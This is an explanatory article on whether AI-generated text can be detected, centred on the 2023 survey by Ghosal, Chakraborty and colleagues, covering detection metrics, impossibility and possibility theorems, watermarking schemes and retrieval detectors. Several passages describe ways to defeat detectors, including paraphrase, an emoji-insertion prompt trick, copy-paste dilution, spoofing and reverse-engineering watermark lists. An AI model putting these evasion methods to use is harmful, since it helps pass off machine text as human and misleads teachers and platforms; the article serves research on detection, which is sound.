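# Can AI-generated text be detected? The 2023 survey by Ghosal and colleagues

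## The survey and the question it asks

AI-generated text detection is the task of determining whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The field was small until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many more researchers joined it. Teachers wanted to know who had written an essay, and online platforms wanted to catch machine-made propaganda and fake reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) collects studies of unaided human judges, many of whom did little better than guessing. In one study, six students who knew such text well averaged 59% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. In another, teachers of English as a second language managed 61% on student essays, and 67% after some practice. So researchers turned to software, and in the spring of 2023 two groups began to disagree in public about whether software could ever detect AI-generated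 text reliably.

*A Survey on the Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reviews the disagreement over whether AI-generated text can be detected, and the literature around it. Its six authors, from the University of Maryland, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 23 October 2023 as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection: A Survey*. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it under its current title the same year. They ran no experiments. Every accuracy figure they give comes from someone else's paper, and those papers tested different models and texts, so the figures for two detectors are often not comparable. The survey organizes and comments on this work and lists open questions.

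### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

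$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model continuing the words "She opened the" might give "door" a probability of 0.40, "window" 0.25, "letter" 0.15, "box" 0.10, and all other tokens 0.10 between them. Greedy decoding picks "door" every time, which makes for repetitive prose. Sampling from the full distribution picks one of the unlikely other tokens one time in ten, and over a paragraph these odd choices add up. Developers therefore usually sample from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, so $k = 2$ leaves only "door" and "window". Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a chosen total, so a total of 0.75 leaves "door", "window" and "letter". After "The jury reached a", where "verdict" alone might have a probability of 0.90, the same total leaves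 only "verdict".

Most of the evidence a detector can use comes from how the model draws each token. The developer controls this draw and can bias it in a secret pattern or keep a copy of the resulting text. An outsider, who has only the finished text, can estimate how probable its tokens were. Models tend to choose probable tokens more often than people do, but developers train models to imitate human writing, so this gap may narrow as the models improve.

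### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a rule that gives each text $s$ a score $d(s)$ and labels the text AI-generated if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. As an invented example, suppose a detector gives every essay a whole-number score from 1 to 5, and someone tries it on 100 human essays and 100 AI essays.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 50 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
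| AI essays | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 |

With the threshold at 3, the detector catches 85 of the 100 AI essays, a true-positive rate of 85%, and wrongly flags 20 of the 100 human ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates without changing anything else about the detector. At 4, it wrongly flags 5 human essays and misses 35 AI essays. At 5, it wrongly flags only 1 human essay but misses 60 AI essays.

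Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The essays above make 10,000 pairs of one human and one AI essay. The AI essay scores higher in 8,435 of them and ties in 990, so AUROC is $(8{,}435 + 495)/10{,}000$, or about 0.89.

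The score of 0.89 is an average over many thresholds, including ones that no school could use. If a university receives 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, a detector with the threshold set at 3 flags about 43 of the AI essays and 190 of the human ones, so more than four in five accusations are false. Even with the threshold at 5, about a third are false. Fraser and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate at a low value and report the true-positive rate there. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector in this example has a true-positive rate of 40%.

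The two measures can differ much more than this. If five of the hundred human essays scored above every AI essay and the other ninety-five scored below every one, AUROC would be 0.95, but the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate would be zero. Estimating that rate also takes more data than a toy table can provide, because 1% of 100 human essays is a single essay.

### Possibilities and impossibilities

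Ghosal and colleagues sort the literature into "possibilities" and "impossibilities", two terms from their survey's title. "Possibilities" covers detection methods, which they divide by whether the model's developer has to help.

Prepared detectors require the developer to act when the text is generated. The developer can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that a test with the right key can find. Some watermarks raise the probability of certain tokens. Others leave the probabilities unchanged and use a secret key rather than chance to select tokens. The developer can instead store the model's outputs in a database, and a retrieval detector then searches it for a close match in meaning to the suspect text.

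Post-hoc detectors work from the text alone. Zero-shot detectors use a language model's probabilities and need no training on labelled examples, while trained detectors are classifiers fitted to labelled human and AI texts. The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, someone has to choose a threshold before using such a detector, and choosing it sensibly usually takes sample texts.

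Prepared and post-hoc detectors test for different things. A watermark test checks whether one particular model wrote the text. Under the formal definition that Ghosal and colleagues adopt, it returns 0 for any other model's output, just as it would for a person's writing, so a negative result cannot clear a student who may have used a different chatbot. Post-hoc detectors usually aim to determine whether any model wrote the text. Ghosal and colleagues say that this task is generally believed to be harder, and that post-hoc detection is the only option where people run freely available models without the developer's cooperation.

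"Impossibilities" covers ways of defeating detectors, in four groups:

- A paraphrase attack rewords an AI text so that its meaning stays and the detector's signal weakens. A second model can do the rewording, or a person can.
- A generative attack uses the prompt to make the model write in a disguise that the user can undo. In the best-known version, the user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis.
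- A copy-paste attack buries AI passages in a longer human document, which dilutes the signal.
- Spoofing makes human-written text register as AI-generated, for instance to pin abusive writing on a company's model.

In terms of the essay table, spoofing raises the false-positive rate, while the other attacks lower the true-positive rate. A detector can handle one of these failures well and the other badly.

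"Impossibilities" is too strong a word for most of the work the survey puts under that label. An attack that defeats a watermark shows only that this watermark fails against that attack, and another detector might have withstood it. Only an argument about every possible detector could establish impossibility. The survey discusses one such argument, from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023). The taxonomy therefore groups a mathematical limit on all detectors with practical attacks that a better detector might withstand.

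Ghosal and colleagues warn against reading the labels too literally, because "the claim of possibility or impossibility requires additional context about the problem". That context differs across the settings they discuss, which include social media, classrooms, phishing, customer support and copyright. A platform that suspects a bot account can gather many of its posts before deciding. An instructor may have only one essay per student, and a false accusation can damage a career, but the instructor knows the essay question and can see beforehand how several models answer it. On this view, whether detection is feasible depends on how much text is available, which false-positive rate is acceptable and how much evidence the decision requires, so an unqualified yes or no is an incomplete answer to the question "can AI-generated text be detected?"

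### Where the authors stood

Five of the survey's six authors had already contributed to the debate it covers. Four of them, Chakraborty, Bedi, Manocha and Huang, had written *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) with Sicheng Zhu and Bang An, and posted it that April. Chakraborty and colleagues argue there that detection remains possible, given enough text, unless human and machine writing are statistically indistinguishable. The International Conference on Machine Learning published their paper in 2024 as a position paper, its category for arguing a point of view. The fifth, Jonas Geiping, had co-written both of the 2023 papers led by John Kirchenbauer on the green-list watermark, which nudges a model towards a changing, secretly chosen part of its vocabulary. Ghosal, the lead author, had not worked on any of these papers.

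Sadasivan and colleagues, also at Maryland, made the opposing case in their impossibility paper, which they posted in March 2023, a few weeks before the reply. Their paper shares no authors with the survey.

Ghosal and colleagues sometimes rely on their own work. When they discuss the conditions for detection, they present the impossibility result, answer it with the theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues, and then cite the Kirchenbauer group's experiments as corroboration. Four of the survey's co-authors worked on the theorem, and a fifth worked on the experiments. That does not make the theorem or the experiments wrong, but support from a group with no stake would carry more weight.

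Ghosal and colleagues do, however, concede points that partisans might have disputed. They accept that a detector could do no better than chance if the essays of a whole class closely resembled machine-written ones and no further samples were available. They also describe at length how to defeat the watermark that Geiping helped to design, including the emoji trick, which can remove its signal entirely. The survey is a usable guide to the dispute, provided the reader checks its accounts of the theorems and the watermarks against the original papers.

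### Two later surveys

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) cover a wider field in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They posted their first version on 23 October 2023, the same day Ghosal and colleagues posted theirs, and the journal version appeared in Computational Linguistics in March 2025. They searched several databases for work public before November 2023, kept 83 papers, and added newer methods in revision. In their view, Ghosal and colleagues concentrated on attacks and defences, and so left out the reasons for wanting detection, the available datasets and the history of evaluation methods. Wu and colleagues cover all three and include a section on helping human readers spot AI text.

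Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, at the National Research Council Canada, wrote their survey for people who have to choose a detector. They posted it in June 2024, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in 2025. They ask what makes a text easier or harder to detect, in effect expanding on the Maryland authors' remark about context. The survey covers model size, sampling method, language, document length, the match between training and test data, the degree of human involvement, and deliberate evasion.

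The three surveys classify the methods differently. Only Ghosal and colleagues give retrieval its own category. They also class Ghostbuster, which trains a simple classifier on the probabilities from several weaker language models, as a trained detector, while both later surveys class it as a statistical method. The line between zero-shot and trained detectors evidently depends on which part of a method a survey emphasizes.

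Neither later survey openly disputes the framing of possibility against impossibility or organises its material around it. Both lean towards possibility on the theory. Wu and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues to support the view that AI text is detectably different from human text, and cite Sadasivan and colleagues on how paraphrasing weakens detection. Fraser and colleagues likewise report Chakraborty and colleagues' possibility theorem as proved and draw on Sadasivan and colleagues' impossibility paper for its attacks.

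They depart further from the Maryland survey over the two-way choice between "human" and "AI". Fraser and colleagues place AI text on a scale. At one end, a model writes a story from a one-line prompt. Next come texts that a model writes to a given headline or message, followed by existing texts that it paraphrases, translates or polishes. At the far end, people and models write parts of the same document. Detection generally gets harder along that scale. As a matter of policy, Wu and colleagues would label a text AI-generated even after a person has made small edits to it, but not a person's own writing after a model has corrected the grammar.

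## What theory permits and forbids

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, the preprint of the survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), bases its account of the theory on two theorems. Sadasivan and colleagues proved an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this limit rises as the detector sees more text from the same source. Both theorems depend on the total variation distance between human and machine writing.

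### Total variation distance

Suppose that every possible text has one probability of coming from a person and another of coming from a model. Take any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "moreover", and compare the total probability that each source gives to the set. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap that any set can produce:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\max_{E}\,\bigl|P_M(E)-P_H(E)\bigr|=\tfrac12\sum_{s}\bigl|P_M(s)-P_H(s)\bigr|$$

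TV is 0 if the model $M$ and the human source $H$ write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose we know only each essay's score in the invented example used earlier. The set of scores with the widest gap between the AI and human shares is 3 or more, which includes 85% of the AI essays and 20% of the human ones, so TV is 0.65.

### A ceiling on every detector

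The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold also form a set. The model's probability for that set is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the human probability is the false-positive rate (FPR), so the gap between the two rates cannot exceed TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\min(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV},\,1)$$

Write $x$ for the false-positive rate and $t$ for TV. The highest possible curve of TPR against FPR starts at $t$, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1 at $x=1-t$, and stays there. AUROC cannot exceed the area under it:

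$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-t}(x+t)\,dx+\int_{1-t}^{1}1\,dx=\frac12+t-\frac{t^2}{2}$$

The main theorem of *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* shows that the total variation distance (TV) between any two sources limits the AUROC of any detector. AUROC can be at most 0.595 when TV is 0.1, 0.68 when TV is 0.2, and 0.875 when TV is 0.5.

For a school, the inequality before integration matters more. Catching 90% of AI essays with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, no detector can achieve this if the two sources overlap by even slightly more than 11%.

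### How far apart are the two sources?

The theorem gives a limit on detection for any value of TV, but it does not determine that value. To conclude that detection will fail, one must also believe that TV is small or will become small as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments to support it.

In the first experiment, they generated three-token sequences from a random table of transition probabilities and trained small single-layer LSTMs, an older type of neural network, on 20,000 of them. The language was small enough for them to compute TV exactly, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the second experiment, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with WebText, a collection of web pages. Real text has too many possible sequences to count, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token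 with its group's label. The estimated TV between the label sequences fell with model size at every sequence length they tried.

We can infer little about current models from either experiment. Merging tokens can hide a difference between two sources but cannot create one, so apart from sampling error, the GPT-2 figures are lower limits on the true distance. A lower limit can fall while the true distance stays high. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text. Developers now train models further to give helpful answers, and Chakraborty and colleagues observe that a model built to help people write well may differ from human writers for that reason.

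A working detector gives more direct evidence, because its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate can never exceed TV. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, trained a classifier on human texts and on versions by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok. At one setting, it caught 98.7% of the AI texts in their government category and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the human ones, so TV between those two collections is at least roughly 0.97. On 2,000 human and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, an outside benchmark, it caught 90.6% and wrongly flagged 12.7%, which gives a lower bound of about 0.78. The AI models tested are older than the best models of late 2026, and the lower bounds apply only to these collections. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that TV was already near zero for ordinary model output.

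Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text must eventually vanish. Training raises the probability that a model gives to human text, so Ganie reasons that enough data and a large enough model will bring the two distributions together. Ganie combines this with two textbook facts. If human and AI texts are equally common, a detector's lowest possible error rate is $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the human ones.

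Both facts are correct and neither is new. The dispute is over the convergence, and ordinary sampling practice works against it. Top-k and nucleus sampling give zero probability to some tokens that people occasionally write. That makes $D$ infinite, so Pinsker's inequality sets no limit. Ganie also proposes a trade-off between certainty about authorship and the naturalness of the text, but bases it on an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and does not derive it.

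In a technical sense, TV is always close to 1. Software draws tokens with a pseudorandom generator, so for a given prompt each starting seed yields one fixed text, and a person would almost never write any of these texts. The Kirchenbauer group raised this as an objection to the theorem. Sadasivan and colleagues replied with a second theorem, which shows that if the generator is cryptographically secure, no detector with a feasible running time can gain more than a negligible advantage from the pseudorandomness. This limit doesn't apply to watermarking, because the detector has a secret key.

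### More samples from the same source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* starts from the same inequality and changes what the detector has to judge. The detector receives $n$ texts, all from one source and each drawn independently. Call the distance between human and machine collections of this size $\mathrm{TV}_n$. Unless TV for a single text is exactly zero, $\mathrm{TV}_n$ approaches 1 as the collection grows:

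$$\mathrm{TV}_n=1-\exp(-nI+o(n))$$

Here $I$ is the Chernoff information, a positive number that is larger when the sources are easier to tell apart, and $o(n)$ stands for terms that become negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows. Replacing TV with $\mathrm{TV}_n$ in the AUROC bound gives the maximum AUROC for $n$ samples.

A higher ceiling does not guarantee a good detector, so Chakraborty and colleagues also describe one that works. Choose the set of texts that the model favours most, where its probability exceeds the human probability by TV. Count how many of the $n$ samples fall in the set, and blame the model if the count passes the midpoint between what a person and the model would produce on average. A standard bound on such counts limits each kind of error to a probability of at most $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2)$. To reach a chosen AUROC, it is therefore enough to have on the order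 of

$$n\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}$$

samples. They state the theorem as if it gave the number required, but the proof shows only that this many suffice. Some sources need far fewer. If one in ten of a model's texts contained a phrase that no person ever writes, and nothing else set them apart, TV would be 0.1. Yet 44 samples would expose the model 99% of the time, with no false positives.

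The experiments used news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with machine versions written by GPT-2. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 when given two passages from the same source together. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the paired set-up probably helped.

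They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the frequencies of word sequences, and got 0.58 for single words and 0.97 for sequences of six. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so this method would probably appear to separate two sets of human articles as well. Their tests of ready-made detectors are more convincing. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifiers and of the commercial detector ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts got longer, including on output from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

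### A worked example

Suppose 50% of a person's posts and 60% of a model's posts open with a question, and nothing else distinguishes them. The TV for a single post is 0.1. With more posts, the best detector counts how many open with a question. Out of 100 posts, the person averages 50 and the model 60, and each count typically differs from its average by about 5.

| Posts from one account | AUROC | AI accounts caught at 1% false positives |
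|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 96% |

To hold false positives to 1% with 100 posts per account, the detector can flag an account only if about 62 or more posts open with a question. The model averages 60, so the detector misses most AI accounts. Catching 90% of them at the same false positive rate would take about 320 posts. A platform that looked only at the AUROC of 0.92 for 100 posts might think 100 posts were enough.

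### Errors in the published accounts

Ghosal and colleagues make two mistakes when they report this result in the preprint. They drop the minus sign and print $\mathrm{TV}_n$ as $1-\exp(nI+o(n))$, which would make the distance negative for large $n$. They also write that the number of samples needed grows "exponentially" as human and machine writing overlap more. In their own formula, the number grows as the inverse square of TV, so halving TV quadruples it. The exponential rate describes how fast $\mathrm{TV}_n$ approaches 1 as samples accumulate.

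Chakraborty and colleagues also wrongly claim that a likelihood-ratio detector always attains the AUROC ceiling. Such a detector compares the probability of a text under the model with its probability under the human source, and no detector does better. But its true-positive rate is guaranteed to equal the false-positive rate plus TV only at the threshold where it flags exactly the texts that the model is at least as likely to write as a person is. To attain the ceiling, it would have to reach that sum, up to a maximum of 100%, at every threshold. In the example above, the ceiling for one post is 0.595, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.55. For the essay scores, the ceiling is about 0.94 and the best achievable AUROC is 0.89.

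In general, the best AUROC lies between $\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}$ and the ceiling. The lower limit holds because the curve of a likelihood-ratio detector never falls below the straight lines that join its two ends to the guaranteed point. Sadasivan and colleagues showed only that, for a given human source, one can construct a machine source for which the best AUROC reaches the ceiling. This machine source gives no probability to the texts that people are most likely to write, and moves the probability those texts had to texts that nobody writes.

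The sample-size theorem still holds after the correction. Redoing the proof with the lower limit shows that $\frac{2}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}$ samples are sufficient. This expression has the same form as before, with a constant of 2 in front.

### A bot account and a student essay

The two theorems are compatible. They give the same upper bound on detection when $n=1$, and the second shows how that bound changes as $n$ grows. The dispute is about how often a detector can count on having more samples. The survey's examples include a bot account, where a detector can collect many posts, and a student essay, where it may have only one sample.

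With 400 posts from a suspected bot, the nearly useless signal in the example above catches 96% of AI accounts. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a person may contribute to what the bot publishes. If a person wrote a random half of the posts, 55% of all the posts would open with a question, the distance per post would halve, and the platform would need about four times as many posts.

An instructor with one essay cannot raise $n$, so the ceiling depends on TV for whole essays of that length on that question. TV can be much larger for essays than for single sentences, because an essay contains many sentences. Ghosal and colleagues therefore suggest that instructors set a minimum length. Collecting a student's essays over a year would add samples, but they would all come from the model only if the student used it every time. If the student used it once, the instructor would have only one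 relevant essay, and 90% detection at 1% false positives would still require a TV of at least 0.89.

### What the theorems take for granted

The likelihood-ratio detector needs the exact probability of a text under each source, and nobody can compute the human one. A TV near 1 therefore guarantees that a good detector exists but doesn't show how to build one. If the model is unknown too, the detector must estimate both probabilities.

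The assumption that samples are independent is also doubtful, since sentences in one document share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by dividing the samples into groups, such as one for each topic in an article, and treating the groups as independent. Within a group, each sentence tends to resemble the ones before it, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how strongly. Detection takes more samples when the groups are larger or the resemblance is stronger.

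They conclude that detection remains possible for any positive TV. However, the extra term in their formula grows with the amount of text, and their proof works only if the resemblance, roughly averaged over the samples, stays below half of TV. With a TV of 0.1 and topics of ten sentences, the strength of the resemblance would have to stay under about 0.06. Above that, the theorem doesn't establish whether detection is possible. The survey's copy of the formula is even harder to use because it has two different symbols for TV.

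Ghosal and colleagues criticize the impossibility result for assuming a single "monolithic" distribution of human text. The criticism is only partly fair, since the theorem holds for any human source, including one person. The problem arises in applying either theorem, because a false-positive rate measured on people in general can be wrong for a particular writer. If a model closely imitates one group's style, a detector must either flag that group often or miss much of the model's output.

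Zhou and colleagues found this variety in practice. They set a separate threshold for each of their eight categories, from legislation to user reviews, because human texts scored so differently across them. The guarantee in their title is that the false-positive rate converges to the chosen level as the collection of human reference texts grows, assuming that new human texts resemble the collection. The guarantee does not cover the detection rate. With the level set at 1%, the detector caught 45% of the GPT-4 texts from RAID, despite an AUROC of 0.954 on that benchmark.

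Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, prove a new result for a whole class of human writers instead of a single human source. (This is Saptarshi Chakraborty, not the survey's Souradip Chakraborty.) Each writer, like the model, chooses the next token with probabilities that depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. At every position, an editor overrides the model's choice with probability $\epsilon$, using any strategy. A successful test must work for every writer in the class and against every editing strategy.

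For each writer, there is a token and context where the model's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor, and $r$ is the smallest of these factors across the class. If $\epsilon\ge 1-1/r$, some editing strategy makes the AI text follow one writer's distribution exactly. Any test's worst-case false-positive and false-negative rates then add up to at least 1, which is no better than a coin toss, however long the text is. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, some test has error rates that both approach zero as the text grows. For example, when $r$ is 1.25, editing a fifth of the tokens is enough to defeat every detector.

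With enough editing, extra text therefore adds no evidence, whereas without editing, detection fails only if the model writes exactly like someone in the class. The result is still far from practice, because the editor would need to know a human writer's probabilities, and the test requires the class of writers and the amount of editing, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are generally unavailable. Because $r$ depends on the most lopsided token in any context, it may also be very large for real models. Even heavily edited text could then be detected in principle, but the theorem does not give the length required.

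## How the detectors work

Unlike a likelihood-ratio detector, a watermark test doesn't need an estimate of how likely a human would be to write the text. Text written without the key can match the watermark's pattern only by luck, so elementary statistics is enough to calculate the chance of a false alarm. In terms of the theorems, the watermark increases the total variation distance between the model's writing and everyone else's.

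### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. For every new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It hashes the preceding token, which turns it into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number.
2. It uses this number to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
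3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit, or raw score, of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The same preceding token always gives the same split, so a detector with the hash function can rebuild every green list from the text without the model or the prompt.

Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$. If the green tokens had a total probability of $G$ beforehand, a green token that had probability $p$ now has

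$$\hat p=\frac{e^{\delta}p}{e^{\delta}G+1-G}$$

Take the earlier example, "She opened the", and suppose that "window", "box" and half of the unlisted tokens (measured by probability) are green, so $G$ is 0.40. With $\delta=2$, the chance of a green token rises to 0.83. The probability of "window" rises from 0.25 to 0.52, while that of "door", which is red, falls from 0.40 to 0.11. The probabilities change little when the model is almost certain of the next token. For example, a red token with a probability of 0.999 stays above 0.99. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that forbids red tokens, but it would stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red.

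To test a text of $N$ tokens, the detector counts the green ones and computes how far the count exceeds what chance would give:

$$z=\frac{\text{green}-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, a 200-token text written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens. If the text has 130, $z$ is $30/\sqrt{50}$, or 4.24. This is above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, so the detector would flag the text. In theory, that threshold flags 3 human texts in 100,000. In a 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens, $z$ would be only 1.90, and about 3 in 100 human texts would score that high.

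They tried this on 200-token continuations of news articles by OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The watermarked texts averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, in which each token largely determined the next. Some were near copies of human writing the model had memorized.

The theoretical false-positive rate is calculated as if each token were an independent trial. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name gains a green token every time. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this. Ghosal and colleagues report that Fernandez and colleagues (2023) combined that fix with an exact binomial test, and that the observed false-positive rates then closely matched the theoretical ones. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that even the binomial test is strictly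 valid only if the software decides each token's colour independently, without forcing the green list to an exact size.

### How many tokens should set the split?

The split can depend on more than one preceding token, or on none. Using more preceding tokens makes the watermark harder to reverse-engineer but easier to damage, because a detector can recover a token's original colour only if that token and all the preceding tokens used for the split are unchanged.

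Suppose that 160 of 200 tokens are green, so $z$ is 8.5, and an editor who doesn't know the lists replaces a random fifth of the tokens. Each token that loses its original colour has a 50% chance of being green.

| Preceding tokens that set the split | Tokens that keep their colour | Expected $z$ after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.8 |

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use no preceding tokens, so a single green list applies to everything the model writes. They prove that this watermark survives about twice as many edits as the version with one preceding token, because each edit can change only one token's colour. The factor is slightly lower, at 1.8, in the bounds that Ghosal and colleagues reproduce from the paper when half the vocabulary is green.

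The watermark depends on keeping the list secret. Anyone who collects enough output can work out the list from the words the model overuses, then remove or forge the watermark. Zhao and colleagues reply that a useful attack is surprisingly hard without access to the original model, and that the developer can change the list occasionally.

A fixed list also weakens one of the survey's claims. Ghosal and colleagues write that watermark detection avoids the bias of other detectors against non-native writers, because its false-positive rate doesn't depend on the text. But Zhao and colleagues' guarantee applies to a fixed text and a randomly chosen key. Once the developer has chosen a key, a writer whose favourite words happen to be green may score high in essay after essay. Lists that change with the context make this less likely.

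In a second paper from 2023, the Kirchenbauer group looked for a compromise. One of their schemes hashes each token in the context separately and seeds the split with the smallest hash. An edit to the context then changes the split only if it changes the smallest hash. Ghosal and colleagues report that this held up much better under paraphrasing than hashing the whole context together, but produced less varied text.

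### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, devised a different kind of watermark in the autumn of 2022. It doesn't favour any part of the vocabulary. For each candidate token $v$, the secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest

$$r_v^{1/p_v}$$

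where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. If "door" has probability 0.40 and draws 0.50, it scores 0.18. If "window" has probability 0.25 and draws 0.70, it scores 0.24 and beats "door". Over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model's own probabilities say it should. The winners tend to have $r_v$ close to 1, however, so the detector recomputes the numbers and adds up $\ln\frac{1}{1-r_v}$ for the tokens in the text. Unwatermarked text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more.

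The same context always produces the same numbers, so someone who saw many outputs with phrases in common might notice that the choices were linked. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, remove this weakness. They encode the tokens as bits and let the model write the opening with ordinary randomness, until the opening is so improbable that no other response is likely to share it. This opening, $r$, then acts as a label for the response. For each later bit, the key, the label and the bit's position give a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the software writes a 1 if $u$ is no greater than the model's probability of a 1. The detector scores each bit as

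$$s=\begin{cases}\ln\frac{1}{u} & \text{if the bit is 1}\\[4pt] \ln\frac{1}{1-u} & \text{if the bit is 0}\end{cases}$$

The detector doesn't know where the label ends, so it tries every possible opening. Text from any other source has an average score of 1 per bit. Watermarked text averages $1+H\ln 2$, where $H$ is the bit's entropy. This average is 1.69 when both values are equally likely and 1 when only one value is possible. Christ and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the watermarked model from the original, even by sending it many prompts of their choice. They also prove that an attacker with strong access to the model can remove the watermark.

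The survey's preprint misprints the first case of this score as $\ln u$, without the reciprocal, so a watermarked 1 lowers the total while a watermarked 0 raises it. When both bit values are equally likely, the printed score averages zero for watermarked and ordinary text alike, so the detector can't use it to tell them apart. Ghosal and colleagues also leave out the random opening and compute $u$ from all the preceding bits. Under the scheme they describe, a given prompt would always produce the same answer, which anyone could discover by asking twice.

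SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024, belongs to the same family. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain how it works in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's distribution, and a probable token may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom "g-value", then runs a knockout tournament in which higher g-values win. The detector averages the g-values of the tokens in a text. The "non-distortionary" setting preserves the distribution of any single response, while another setting changes it to make the signal stronger.

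Nemecek and colleagues tested the non-distortionary setting on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On programming problems, the share of correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points for Llama but did not measurably fall for Gemma. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages, compared with 98.4% for the green-list watermark. The comparison is rough because the green-list figure came from OPT-1.3B, an older model whose word choices were probably less predictable, and because Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest SynthID detector. On code, detection was barely better than guessing.

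### Searching a database of outputs

The retrieval detector, which Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches the developer's stored outputs for text with a similar meaning. Because it doesn't depend on exact tokens, rewording weakens it less than it weakens a watermark. But the developer must keep its users' conversations, and Ghosal and colleagues note that privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR may limit this. They suggest courts could still use such databases when a party to a case requests access.

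### Who watermarks text, and what the law requires

OpenAI tested Aaronson's scheme but decided not to deploy it. Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and later extended it to many older models. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be unreliable on some of those older models if the user changes the sampling settings. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it is still working on marking text.

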